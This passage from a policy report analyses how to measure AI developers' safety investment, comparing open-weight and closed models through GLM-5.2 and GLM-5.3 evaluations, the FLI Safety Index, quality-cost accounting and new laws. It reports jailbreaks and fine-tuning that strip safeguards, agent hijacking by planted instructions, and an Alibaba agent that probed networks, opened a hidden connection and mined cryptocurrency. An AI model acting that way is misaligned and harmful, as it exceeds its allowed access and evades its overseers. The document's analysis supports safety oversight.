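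The second step holds only for copies that other people run, not for a developer's own hosted service. According to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), Zhipu said it had added several layers of protection to its model GLM-5.3: screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to reject malicious tasks. Zhipu itself has to pay for the screening and monitoring on its own service.

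If both steps hold, an open-weight developer can have a smaller safety staff than its rival and still put equal effort into the work both must do. But some pre-release work matters more for an open release, so an open-weight developer that matched its rival's 80 people on shared work might still be doing too little.

### The argument from irreversible release

The opposing argument starts from the fact that nobody can recall published weights, so safety depends entirely on the work done before release. That work usually leaves evidence that outsiders can find, such as test results, outside testers' reports, a delayed release, or a safety framework (a document setting out how a company will assess and manage severe risks). An open-weight developer that shows none of these has probably not done the work.

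This argument avoids the problems of counting staff, but it relies on outsiders knowing what to look for. Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released on 16 June 2026, is a good test because two organisations examined it.

SaferAI, a non-profit that studies how AI companies manage risk, tested Zhipu's GLM-5.2 on offensive hacking tasks and on biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. The model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's account of a TechCrunch report. SaferAI judged it to be only a few months behind two closed models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, in these fields. Claude refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it. Zhipu had published no safety framework for GLM-5.2 and did not answer TechCrunch's questions.

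*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports more mixed results. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 hacking requests with a plainly malicious purpose, even when the testers added public jailbreaks. It refused none of ten tasks that involved building working exploits but had no openly malicious purpose. SaferAI's result would fit this pattern if its tasks also had no openly malicious purpose. In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones.

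CAISI's comparison also mixes safeguards in a model's weights with safeguards outside them, which the cost-structure argument tries to separate. CAISI tested the American models as the public gets them, with any classifiers their developers had set up. It downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, without any filters that Zhipu may use on its service. Some of the American models' refusals may therefore have come from safeguards outside the weights.

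Refusing isn't always the safer choice, either. Security staff need exploits to test their own systems, and Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. A closed developer can give a more permissive model to organisations it has checked, while an open-weight developer has to choose one setting for everyone.

Zhipu's lack of published results is harder to excuse. The company reported how well GLM-5.2 wrote code, but CAISI found no Zhipu results on hacking ability, safeguards, or resistance to hijacking. In a hijacking, instructions planted in an email or document take over an AI agent. None of these tests requires a hosted service with customers. In CAISI's own hijacking tests, none of the 31 public attacks succeeded, so Zhipu either had a good result it didn't publish or had never tested for hijacking.

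In 2024 Zhipu signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, pledging to develop a framework for severe risks. ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO* notes that it was the only Chinese company to sign at the time, and that it tries to stand out in China as the developer that cares about safety as other countries understand it. Two years after signing, it still had not published a framework, although Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. A few people can write such a document, so neither open release nor a small staff explains why Zhipu had not published one. It evidently had people who could do it, because it later helped Concordia AI write a risk guide for open-weight developers.

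Zhipu showed more signs of safety work with GLM-5.3, which came two months after GLM-5.2. It released the model in stages and published its scores on two hacking benchmarks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The safeguards still seem to have been weak. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that simple techniques bypassed them between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. The study comes from Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, and the Claude models' safeguards probably included classifiers. But if the figures are even roughly right, a developer can show signs of safety work and still release a model that is easy to misuse.

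### When missing traces are excusable

An open-weight developer that has published no safety work can respond to a charge of underinvestment by saying that its release adds little marginal risk, that its model is weak, that it is a small company, or that it did the work without publishing it.

The marginal risk of releasing a model depends on what people could already use. CAISI gave several models 285 difficult hacking puzzles. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 solved 39% of them, DeepSeek's V4 Pro an estimated 32% and GPT-5.5 about 70%. V4 Pro was already available to download, so on this test GLM-5.2 added about seven percentage points to what anyone could run without supervision. Zhipu could use that difference to argue that the release added much less risk than the 39% score suggests. GPT-5.5's score would not fairly support the same argument, because CAISI tested that model with its outer safeguards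 switched off, and ordinary customers use it with them on.

The marginal-risk argument is weakest for the developer with the best open-weight model, as Zhipu probably had in June, according to CAISI. It is much stronger for a developer that releases the fifth-best model a month later. Both still need test results to support it, as OpenAI had for gpt-oss. A developer that hasn't tested its model is only guessing at the marginal risk, so the argument can justify light safeguards but not skipping tests.

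Weak models deserve more leniency. Even Anthropic, which wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, has welcomed industry proposals to exempt less capable ones, such as those from start-ups and universities. A university that publishes a small translation model has no reason to test whether it can help make a pathogen. But it is hard to decide where the exemption should end, and without a common standard, each developer can set the threshold just above its own model.

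A small company will naturally employ fewer people than Anthropic, but its size doesn't make its models safer. Zhipu had revenue of $105 million in 2025, so a $1 million programme of tests on modified models would have taken about 1% of it. CAISI reports that by July 2026 investors valued the company at $65 billion, about ten times its value when it listed its shares in January. A company in that position can afford the tests. A start-up with ten employees and a very capable model might not be able to, but in that case it perhaps shouldn't publish the weights.

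The fourth reply, that safety work may go unpublished, is the strongest objection to the argument from missing traces. The Future of Life Institute concedes that outsiders have trouble telling poor transparency from poor practice. Its reviewers raised the grades of Zhipu and Alibaba slightly because both have dedicated safety teams, although neither company had published a framework, which is one of the usual traces.

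A developer's silence about its safety tests is stronger evidence of carelessness when careful developers usually publish theirs. Suppose an outsider thinks a developer is equally likely to be careful or careless. If 80% of careful developers publish convincing tests and 20% of careless ones publish something that looks similar, silence raises the chance of carelessness from 50% to 80%. If only 40% of careful developers publish, and the figure for careless ones stays the same, silence raises it to 57%. The second case may be closer to the truth in China, where companies work under binding rules and have less of a tradition of voluntary public documentation. The institute gave its reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation for this reason.

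### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, published its index in July 2026. It covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. The institute's staff collected public documents, news reports and benchmark results up to 3 June and sent each company 35 questions. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Zhipu answered.

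Seven outside experts then graded the companies against absolute standards, each covering the areas they knew. They could weigh the indicators within an area as they liked. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area, then averaged the six area grades. The table shows the overall grades and those for three of the areas.

| Developer | Overall grade (score) | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks |
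|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- |
| Zhipu | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F |

No company scored above C+. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan for reducing the risk of losing control of AI "sensible but entirely inadequate". By this panel's standards, even Anthropic, which leads its rivals, does less than the risk warrants. The standards are strict, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long called for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several panel members share its concerns.

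Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open-source efforts. It said that because its models are open-weight, businesses decide how to adapt and deploy them and can add the safety controls they need. This is true, but it means that Mistral's customers pay for those controls.

At least two of the 37 indicators favour developers that control access to their weights. One concerns protection against fine-tuning that removes safeguards, and the other concerns watermarks on a model's output, which users of a downloaded model can often remove. *Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025), the Future of Life Institute's evidence sheet for the fine-tuning indicator in the previous edition, records that Zhipu fully released the weights of GLM-4.6 without tamper-resistant safeguards. Another entry reads "Frontier model weights protected". Keeping the weights private protects the safeguards but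 requires no extra effort from a closed developer. Open release can also help a company's grade, because the privacy indicator records whether customers can run its best model on their own machines.

The fine-tuning and watermark indicators have a limited effect on the overall scores because both belong to the current-harms area, which makes up a sixth of the total. If the reviewers had given Zhipu a B- there, as they gave Anthropic, instead of a C-, its overall score would have risen by about 0.17, to 1.05, still well below Meta's. Current harms was Zhipu's best area. A B- in this area would have raised Mistral's overall score by at most 0.45, to 0.78, enough for a D- but not for a place near the top.

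The open-weight developers fell further behind in risk assessment, where Zhipu, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral all failed. The six indicators in this category cover tests for dangerous capabilities, how hard testers tried to bring them out, trials with human participants, independent review, outside testing before release, and rewards for people who find flaws. A developer can do nearly all of this without hosting its models, so Mistral's objection doesn't explain the failing grades. The grades may partly reflect secrecy, because the panel found little or nothing to assess at these four companies.

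Open release can't fully explain the failures either, because xAI also failed and it keeps its best models closed. The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. Meta, which has a long record of publishing weights, ranked three places above xAI. In the ranking, release policy also overlaps with company size and country. The top three are large American developers of mainly closed models, while the four companies without a published framework are Chinese or French. Nine companies are too few to separate these influences.

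SaferAI's evaluation and the index are not entirely independent either, because SaferAI supplied the indicators and some of the evidence for the index's safety-frameworks area, though it did not grade the companies.

### The July 2026 dispute over open weights

In July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones. Soon after, some American officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July a group of companies published a letter against restrictions, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counts 235 signatories. They include NVIDIA, Meta, Google, Mistral and OpenAI, which signed later, but not Anthropic.

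The signatories accept that developers can't control weights once they release them and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that closed models aren't inherently safe, because they can also be hacked, misused or fail in ways outsiders can't detect. If a few companies hold the most advanced models, each becomes a single point of failure. Open weights let many researchers examine a model, find its flaws and develop safeguards. Defenders also need models as capable as those attackers use. The signatories want rigorous testing, and protections based on demonstrated harms rather than on an assumption that closed systems are safer.

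Anthropic replied three days later in a statement by Amodei. He wrote that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and that models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using open-weights models would not stop criminals, because criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He worries most that authoritarian governments will build the most powerful AI, whether or not they publish it. He also worries about misuse and about models that don't pursue their developers' intended aims. Open weights may make both dangers worse because developers can hardly monitor or withdraw them.

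Amodei agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access, help competition and give customers more control. He disagreed that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers. He thinks attackers may have a large advantage in biology, because a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while a vaccine campaign takes years. He wants developers to settle such questions by testing every sufficiently capable model before release, whether open or closed.

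Both sides have commercial interests. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Amodei rejected the accusation that Anthropic wanted to shield its closed models from competition. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reports that David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, and others warn of regulatory capture, in which safety rules could entrench the largest companies. Many of the signatories sell the chips and cloud services used to run open-weight models, or build their own products on those models.

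Neither side discussed how many safety staff a developer should have. The signatories' point about outside researchers is relevant, though, because those researchers do safety work that never appears in the developer's headcount. AISI says that some of its safety research requires access to weights. Open release therefore adds some free labour and removes some costs. But outside researchers usually start afterwards, so their work doesn't replace testing before release.

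### Telling neglect from a different cost structure

The most direct check is to exclude abuse-handling staff from the closed developer's count and compare the two developers again. If the gap closes, it came from running a service, but if most of it remains, the open-weight developer is doing less of the work that both need to do and has to explain why. No published count makes this comparison possible yet.

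Companies that release both open and closed models allow a clearer comparison, because the same managers, budget and laws apply to both. If Meta tested Muse Spark Open as thoroughly as its closed Muse Wonder, and also tested modified versions, a smaller team for the open model would look like a sensible response to its different costs. It would be neglect to run fewer tests on the open model simply because it earned less money.

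Another sign is whether a developer does more safety work as its models become more dangerous. A developer whose safety costs depend only on its number of customers has no reason to do more testing when a model becomes better at hacking. Zhipu did more safety work for GLM-5.3 than for GLM-5.2, which counts in its favour, even though Fasano and colleagues found the resulting safeguards easy to bypass. A developer that released each new model on the same schedule regardless of test results would look much worse.

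Releasing a model openly does not excuse a developer from protecting users of its own hosted service, so that service is also worth checking. If the developer runs a popular chatbot without working filters or anyone to handle serious complaints, its release policy is probably not the reason it spends little on safety.

Internal monitoring is an even clearer test, because the danger arises before anyone publishes anything. The Future of Life Institute describes an accident at Alibaba in which an experimental agent called ROME, without being told to, probed internal networks during training, opened a hidden connection to an outside machine and used the company's chips to mine cryptocurrency. Alibaba's firewall caught this, but the researchers running the experiment had not noticed. A safety headcount might well leave out the people who maintain that firewall, and it might include the researchers.

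## Measures of safety effort that suit both kinds of developer

Manufacturers and environmental statisticians had to separate useful effort from clean-up costs long before AI developers did. A car maker spends money both on careful design and on repairing the cars that customers bring back. If it counted both as "quality spending", it could raise the total by building worse cars. Likewise, a safety total that combines pre-release tests with abuse handling could rise because a developer released a less safe model.

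### Prevention, inspection and failure

In 1956 the quality expert Armand Feigenbaum divided a company's quality costs into four groups. *Cost of Quality (COQ)*, a guide from ASQ, a professional society for quality managers, still uses them. The last column of the table applies them to AI.

| Cost | At a factory | At an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Planning, specifications, staff training | Data filtering, refusal training, alignment research |
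| Appraisal | Inspections and audits | Risk tests, tests of modified models, classifiers, internal monitoring |
| Internal failure | Scrapping or reworking faulty goods before delivery | Retraining a model that failed its tests, investigating an accident in training |
| External failure | Repairs, warranty claims, complaints | Abuse investigations, bans, repairs to a hosted model |

An output classifier counts as appraisal because it checks each answer before the customer gets it, like an inspector at the end of a production line. A ban counts as external failure because it comes after the customer has misused the service. A failure is internal if it happens before delivery to the customer, so the escape of OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face would count as internal, although the victims were outside the company.

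A fair comparison would count prevention and appraisal as safety effort and list failure costs separately, since a developer shouldn't get credit for having more failures to fix. It would also list classifiers on a hosted service separately from other appraisal, because a developer that only publishes weights has no traffic to inspect.

A factory can learn a lot from its failure costs because customers return faulty goods or make warranty claims. Users don't return downloaded models, so an open-weight developer's external failure costs will be close to zero whether its model is harmless or helps thousands of criminals. A low figure is therefore no evidence of quality. At a closed developer, a rise in these costs could mean more abuse or better detection.

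### Lessons from pollution surveys

Environmental statisticians distinguish end-of-pipe equipment from cleaner production. End-of-pipe equipment, such as a chimney filter, cleans up pollution after a factory has produced it, while cleaner production changes the process so that less pollution arises. An output classifier on a hosted model is similar to end-of-pipe equipment, since it catches harmful answers that the model can still produce. Filtering the training data is closer to cleaner production. A survey that counted only end-of-pipe spending would record almost nothing for a developer that only publishes weights, even if the developer had prepared its training data carefully.

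The American government came close to this mistake in its survey of manufacturers' pollution spending. Until 1994, the survey's definition of pollution abatement included prevention, recycling, treatment and disposal. The 1999 survey narrowed the definition to treatment and left out monitoring and testing. Becker and Shadbegian (2004), in *A Change of PACE*, adjusted for the changes as well as they could and still found that spending had fallen by 27%, and by 60% in the petroleum industry. They suspected that unclear instructions and limited checking of the replies had made the 1999 figures too low. A survey of AI developers could produce a similar false decline if it moved data filtering from "safety" to "data preparation". This would understate the safety spending of open-weight developers most, because filtering is likely to make up more of their safety work.

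Prevention is hard to measure even when a survey includes it, because it is usually part of a larger project. *Redesign of the 2005 Pollution Abatement Costs and Expenditure Survey* (Gallaher, Morgan and Shadbegian, 2008) describes a factory that had bought better spray guns for coating its products. The guns used less coating and gave off fewer fumes, and the staff weren't sure which benefit was the reason for the purchase. AI developers will have the same trouble with training that teaches a model both to refuse dangerous requests and to follow ordinary instructions.

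Factories in the survey were told to report only spending whose main purpose was environmental, and only the extra cost. A factory that bought low-sulphur fuel, for example, could report how much more it cost than ordinary fuel. Under the same rule, if adding safety examples raised the cost of a training stage from $10 million to $10.5 million, the developer would report $500,000.

Factories also misclassify spending. An economist and an engineer visited each of 18 facilities that had volunteered to test the new questionnaire, and found very little real prevention. Some facilities had reported dust filters as prevention because the filters prevented dust from reaching the air. However, *End-of-Pipe or Cleaner Production Measures?* found that 76.8% of facilities in seven countries reported investing mainly in cleaner production. Both findings may be right, since the two groups of facilities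 differ, but the higher figure relies on the facilities' own descriptions.

The visiting team also estimated what the equipment should cost. For operating costs, the facilities had reported about 76% of the team's figure. Most of the gap came from two power companies that had reported no electricity for pollution control because they didn't meter it, although the equipment used 1–5% of what they generated. Without those two, the facilities' figures were 34% higher than the team's. An AI developer that runs safety tests on its own chips may likewise not count the computing as a safety expense. Outside engineers could notice a missing item, but they could hardly tell a safety share of 4% from one of 5%.

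The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that compiles pollution statistics, lists three problems with figures on pollution-control spending, and all of them apply to AI. The first is the baseline, meaning what a company would have spent anyway. A developer would try to stop people paying with stolen cards even if it didn't care about safety. The second is technology that combines production with pollution control, like the spray guns. The third is double-counting. If a developer pays a testing company $2 million and both report it as safety spending, the industry's total rises by $4 million.

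Voluntary surveys can also have low response rates. URS approached 1,097 companies for *Environmental Protection Expenditure by Industry* (2014), a British survey that separates end-of-pipe from integrated investment, and received 227 valid replies. AI developers with the least safety work to report would probably be the least likely to answer.

### An invented example

Suppose closed developer A has 4,000 staff, of whom 1,000 develop models and 200 work on safety. Of the safety staff, 80 do pre-release work and the rest handle abuse. A releases four models a year. Open-weight developer B has 400 staff, of whom 250 develop models and 15 work on safety, all doing pre-release work. B releases five models a year. The last column shows B with only five safety staff.

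| Measure | A | B with 15 safety staff | B with 5 safety staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| All safety staff as a share of all staff | 5% | 3.75% | 1.25% |
| Pre-release safety staff as a share of all staff | 2% | 3.75% | 1.25% |
| Pre-release safety staff per 100 model developers | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Pre-release safety staff per release | 20 | 3 | 1 |

With 15 safety staff, B looks worse than A on the first measure and almost twice as good on the second. Neither comparison is very informative, because A's total includes salespeople and support staff whom B doesn't need. On the third measure, which excludes those staff, B is again behind A, but only slightly.

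The gap is largest when measured per release. B would need 100 pre-release safety staff to match A on this measure, compared with 20 per model developer and only eight as a share of all staff. Safety staff per release is closer to what matters for risk, because testing whether a model can help make a pathogen takes roughly as much work at a company of 400 as at one of 4,000. A small developer that releases five highly capable models a year therefore has a lot of testing to do despite its size.

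But the result depends on what counts as a release. If B's five releases are five sizes of one model, thorough tests of the largest may cover most of the danger from the others. Counting them as one release gives B 15 people per release against A's 20. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, requires a full risk assessment before a model goes on the market but doesn't make developers repeat earlier assessments that still fit. A fair measure would therefore divide staff by the number of releases that needed a new assessment.

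B trails A on every measure in the table because it has only five safety staff. Even if its five models count as one release, it has five people to A's 20. B's different cost structure can't explain the gap, because the last three measures already exclude A's abuse-handling staff. B would need test results to show that five people were enough.

### Candidate measures beyond headcount

Staff numbers measure a developer's input to safety, while some other measures come closer to the resulting public benefit. The table rates seven candidate measures on five criteria. The ratings are judgements, and a stricter reader could lower several of them.

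| Measure | Clear definition | Outside check | Hard to game | Link to risk | Fair to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-release safety staff per full risk assessment | Fair | Poor | Poor | Fair | Good |
| Safety's share of development computing | Poor | Poor | Poor | Poor | Fair |
| Outside testers' days before release | Good | Good | Fair | Fair | Good |
| Time from finished model to release | Fair | Fair | Poor | Poor | Fair |
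| Delays accepted for safety | Fair | Fair | Poor | Fair | Good |
| Effort needed to undo safeguards | Fair | Good | Fair | Good | Fair |
| Remaining risk after release | Poor | Poor | Fair | Good | Good |

One measure of safety effort is the share of a developer's model-development computing power that goes to filtering, safety training, risk tests and internal monitoring. The measure excludes computing used to serve customers from both the safety figure and the total, which makes it fairer to developers that don't run a hosted service.

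The share of computing used for safety still indicates little about risk. Suppose a developer uses 3 million of its 100 million chip-hours on safety. If its next model takes 300 million chip-hours and the same safety work is enough, the share falls from 3% to 1% with no loss of protection. The data filter that O'Brien and colleagues tested takes a smaller share of training computing as models grow. A developer could also raise its share by running a wasteful filter. The absolute number of chip-hours, listed by task, would be more useful because outside engineers could compare it with what each task normally needs.

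**Outside testers' days** are the working days that independent people spend testing a model before its release. Ten testers working for three weeks would make 150 days. The figure is much easier to check than a headcount because the testers can confirm it. But a developer could buy many days from friendly testers or give testers only a heavily filtered version of the model. The EU code defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. For checks after release, it says evaluators should generally get the most capable version, the version with the fewest safeguards and, where available, the models' written reasoning. Days of pre-release testing should count only if the testers have similar access.

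An open-weight developer can partly meet the code's duty to give evaluators access by publishing the weights. Researchers may then spend thousands of days on the model, but that work shouldn't count here because it comes too late to stop the release.

**Time before release.** A long gap between finishing a model and releasing it gives testers time to find problems, but the model may also sit untested during that time. A short gap may mean that the developer did most of its testing during training. Outsiders could check the dates for an open-weight model if the developer registered a digital fingerprint of the finished file with a third party. Anyone who later downloaded the file could confirm that it matched. Users can't do this with a closed model because they can't inspect the file, and the developer may keep changing the model after launch.

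A delay is better evidence of safety effort than a long gap, because the developer gives something up and the delay shows that somebody could hold up a release. OpenAI delayed gpt-oss by about three weeks, and Zhipu delayed GLM-5.3 by two. But a count of delays would be easy to inflate, since a company could announce a date it never expected to meet and call the slip a safety delay. A developer that had planned enough time for tests would have no delays. The reason for a delay and what changed during it are therefore more informative than its length. Under the EU code, developers must describe to the regulator how they decided to proceed and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision.

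Testers can measure how much money, time or training data an attacker needs to undo a model's safeguards and get dangerous help from it. Bengio and colleagues report that fewer than 100 training examples are enough to undo some safeguards.

The result depends heavily on the attack. A safeguard that survives one kind of further training may fail when someone merges the model with another or deletes some of its weights. Outside testers should therefore choose the attacks, and the developer should report the cheapest one that worked. Anyone with the right equipment can repeat the test on an open-weight model, but outsiders need the developer's permission to try anything beyond ordinary use on a closed one.

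On a hosted service, the equivalent measure is how long a skilled person needs to find a jailbreak, which the developer can then block. With open weights, someone who spends $10,000 removing the safeguards can publish the result for thousands of others to use. An open-weight developer will often score worse on this measure than a closed one that worked equally hard. The measure is a somewhat unfair guide to effort, but the difference in protection is real. The EU code allows for this difference by requiring safeguards that withstand attack "taking into account the model's release and distribution strategy".

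**Remaining risk** is the harm that a release could still cause with all its safeguards in place, multiplied by how likely that harm is. All safety spending is supposed to reduce this risk. Under the guide by Tse and colleagues, a developer should publish weights in full only if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable even for versions that other people have modified.

Nobody can estimate this risk precisely. Suppose experts put the yearly chance that a model enables a €10 billion attack at between 0.1% and 2%. The expected yearly loss is then between €10 million and €200 million. That twentyfold range would hide most differences between developers.

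The guide also suggests basing the amount of testing on how an open-weight model compares with the best closed ones. Models that exceed them need the most intensive tests, third-party audits and continued monitoring, models level with them need standardised tests, and models well below them need only simplified tests. This would help define underinvestment, because outsiders could compare a developer's tests with those suggested for its model. But the guide doesn't specify whether a model three months behind the best closed models is "well below" them, and Zhipu, which co-wrote the guide, has an interest in how that is decided.

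No single measure does well on all five criteria. The best pair for comparing developers is the number of days of outside testing and the effort needed to undo safeguards, since people outside the company can check both. Staff and computing figures help explain the results. If a $50 attack can undo B's safeguards and B has one safety employee per release, the small staff is a likely reason.

### What the law requires

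The EU code comes closest to requiring a safety budget. It is a voluntary way for developers of the most advanced models to comply with the EU's AI Act, and its drafters assumed that the safety chapter would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. Companies that sign it promise to match the staff, money, information and computing power they give the people responsible for managing severe risks to the risks of their models. The code sets no minimum amount or percentage. Judging a company's safety resources by the risks of its models fits the idea of underinvestment better than comparing them with its rivals' resources would.

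Under the code, a developer also sends the EU's AI Office a report before releasing a model. The report covers the access and other resources the developer gave to its own evaluation teams and to outside evaluators. The office receives it without redactions, except any that national security law requires, so European officials may soon know how many people tested a model. The public gets a summary only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and the developer can remove sensitive commercial information from it.

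Parts of the code already allow for different cost structures. Developers have to protect a model's weights against theft only until they publish or delete them. All signatories have to gather information about a model's effects after release. The methods they can choose from include watching public forums, code repositories and known malware, which an open-weight developer can do without seeing users' conversations. If a developer also runs its own service, it has to monitor the model there. According to Özcan and colleagues, the code steers open-weight developers towards safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to the companies that use their models. They also cite a report that Mistral had committed to the code.

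California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers of such models with revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework, summaries of their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Developers of covered models must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law does not require spending or staff figures.

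The Californian law also applies to open weights, because it covers making a model available for others to modify or copy. Its revenue threshold could matter more than the type of release. Zhipu earned $105 million in 2025, so even if one of its models passed the computing threshold in 2026, Zhipu would have to publish only basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions, and not a framework or summaries of its risk assessments. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, so a company might break it by publishing an inflated safety headcount, even though it has no duty to publish one.

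New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm Davis Polk describes its main duties, which don't include a safety budget, as filing disclosures, publishing detailed risk management documents and reporting safety incidents, with the heaviest falling on large developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that amendments signed in March brought the act closer to California's law and gave New York's Department of Financial Services broad power to write rules. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that some provisions still differ markedly from California's. The department already examines banks' accounts, so its rules would be a natural place to define safety spending if New York wanted figures.

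### A third of the research budget

In 2024 Yoshua Bengio and other researchers proposed that a third of AI research budgets go to safety. The target is easy to remember, and most companies would have to make a large change to meet it. Anyone enforcing it would first have to decide what counts as safety and what counts as research.

In the invented example, developer A has 1,000 model developers and 80 pre-release safety staff. If these 1,080 people are its research workforce, safety's share is 7.4%. If A reclassified its 120 abuse-handling staff as safety researchers, the share would rise to 16.7%, half the target of one third, without anyone's work changing. Developer B couldn't do this because it has no abuse-handling staff. With 15 safety staff and 250 model developers, its share is 5.7%. To reach the target without cutting other research, A would need 500 safety researchers and B would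 need 125.

Meeting the target would also require expensive computing power. In the first nine months of 2025, a third of MiniMax's spending on research and development computing came to $47 million, almost as much as it spent on all its staff. The company could appear to come closer to the target by labelling ordinary training as safety training.

A spending target makes more sense for unsolved problems than for routine protection. Nobody knows how to make a model's safeguards survive determined tampering, so more research is probably worthwhile even if much of it fails. But if a data filter works and uses less than 1% of training compute, a developer shouldn't have to spend more on it to meet a target. If governments adopted the target, they could apply it to safety research alone and judge filters, classifiers and tests by their results.

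### A reporting form

A developer of either kind could fill in the form below for each major release. Staff figures should include contractors and count two half-time people as one. Spending figures should include only the extra cost of safety. A developer should enter "none" if it didn't do the work, and give a reason if it enters "not applicable". Developer B could enter "not applicable" for staff who protect a hosted service, but DeepSeek could not, because it runs one. Developers could send a regulator any details that would help attackers, instead of publishing them.

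OpenAI has published enough about gpt-oss to fill in much of the line on modified models and to report the delay, but not enough to report the cost of the tests.

| Item | What the developer enters | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Date, open weights or hosted service or both, and whether the model needed a new risk assessment | Anyone |
| Pre-release safety staff | Number of people, beside the number of model developers | Auditor |
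| Staff protecting the developer's own service | Number of people, beside the number of users | Auditor |
| Safety spending | Separate totals for prevention, appraisal before release, protection of the hosted service, and failures | Auditor |
| Safety computing | Chip-hours for filtering, safety training, tests and internal monitoring, beside all development computing | Auditor, outside engineers |
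| Outside testing | Testers' names, days worked before release and versions tested | The testers |
| Tests of modified models | Methods, assumed budget of the attacker and results | Outside testers |
| Effort to undo safeguards | Cheapest successful attack on the weights, and time needed to jailbreak the hosted service | Outside testers, or anyone with the weights |
| Release decision | Date the model was finished, any delay and its reason, and who could have stopped the release | Regulator |
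| Remaining risk | Estimated range with safeguards working and with them removed, compared with models already available | Regulator, outside testers |
| Work left to others | Safeguards that hosts and users have to supply, and tools the developer gives them | Hosts and users |
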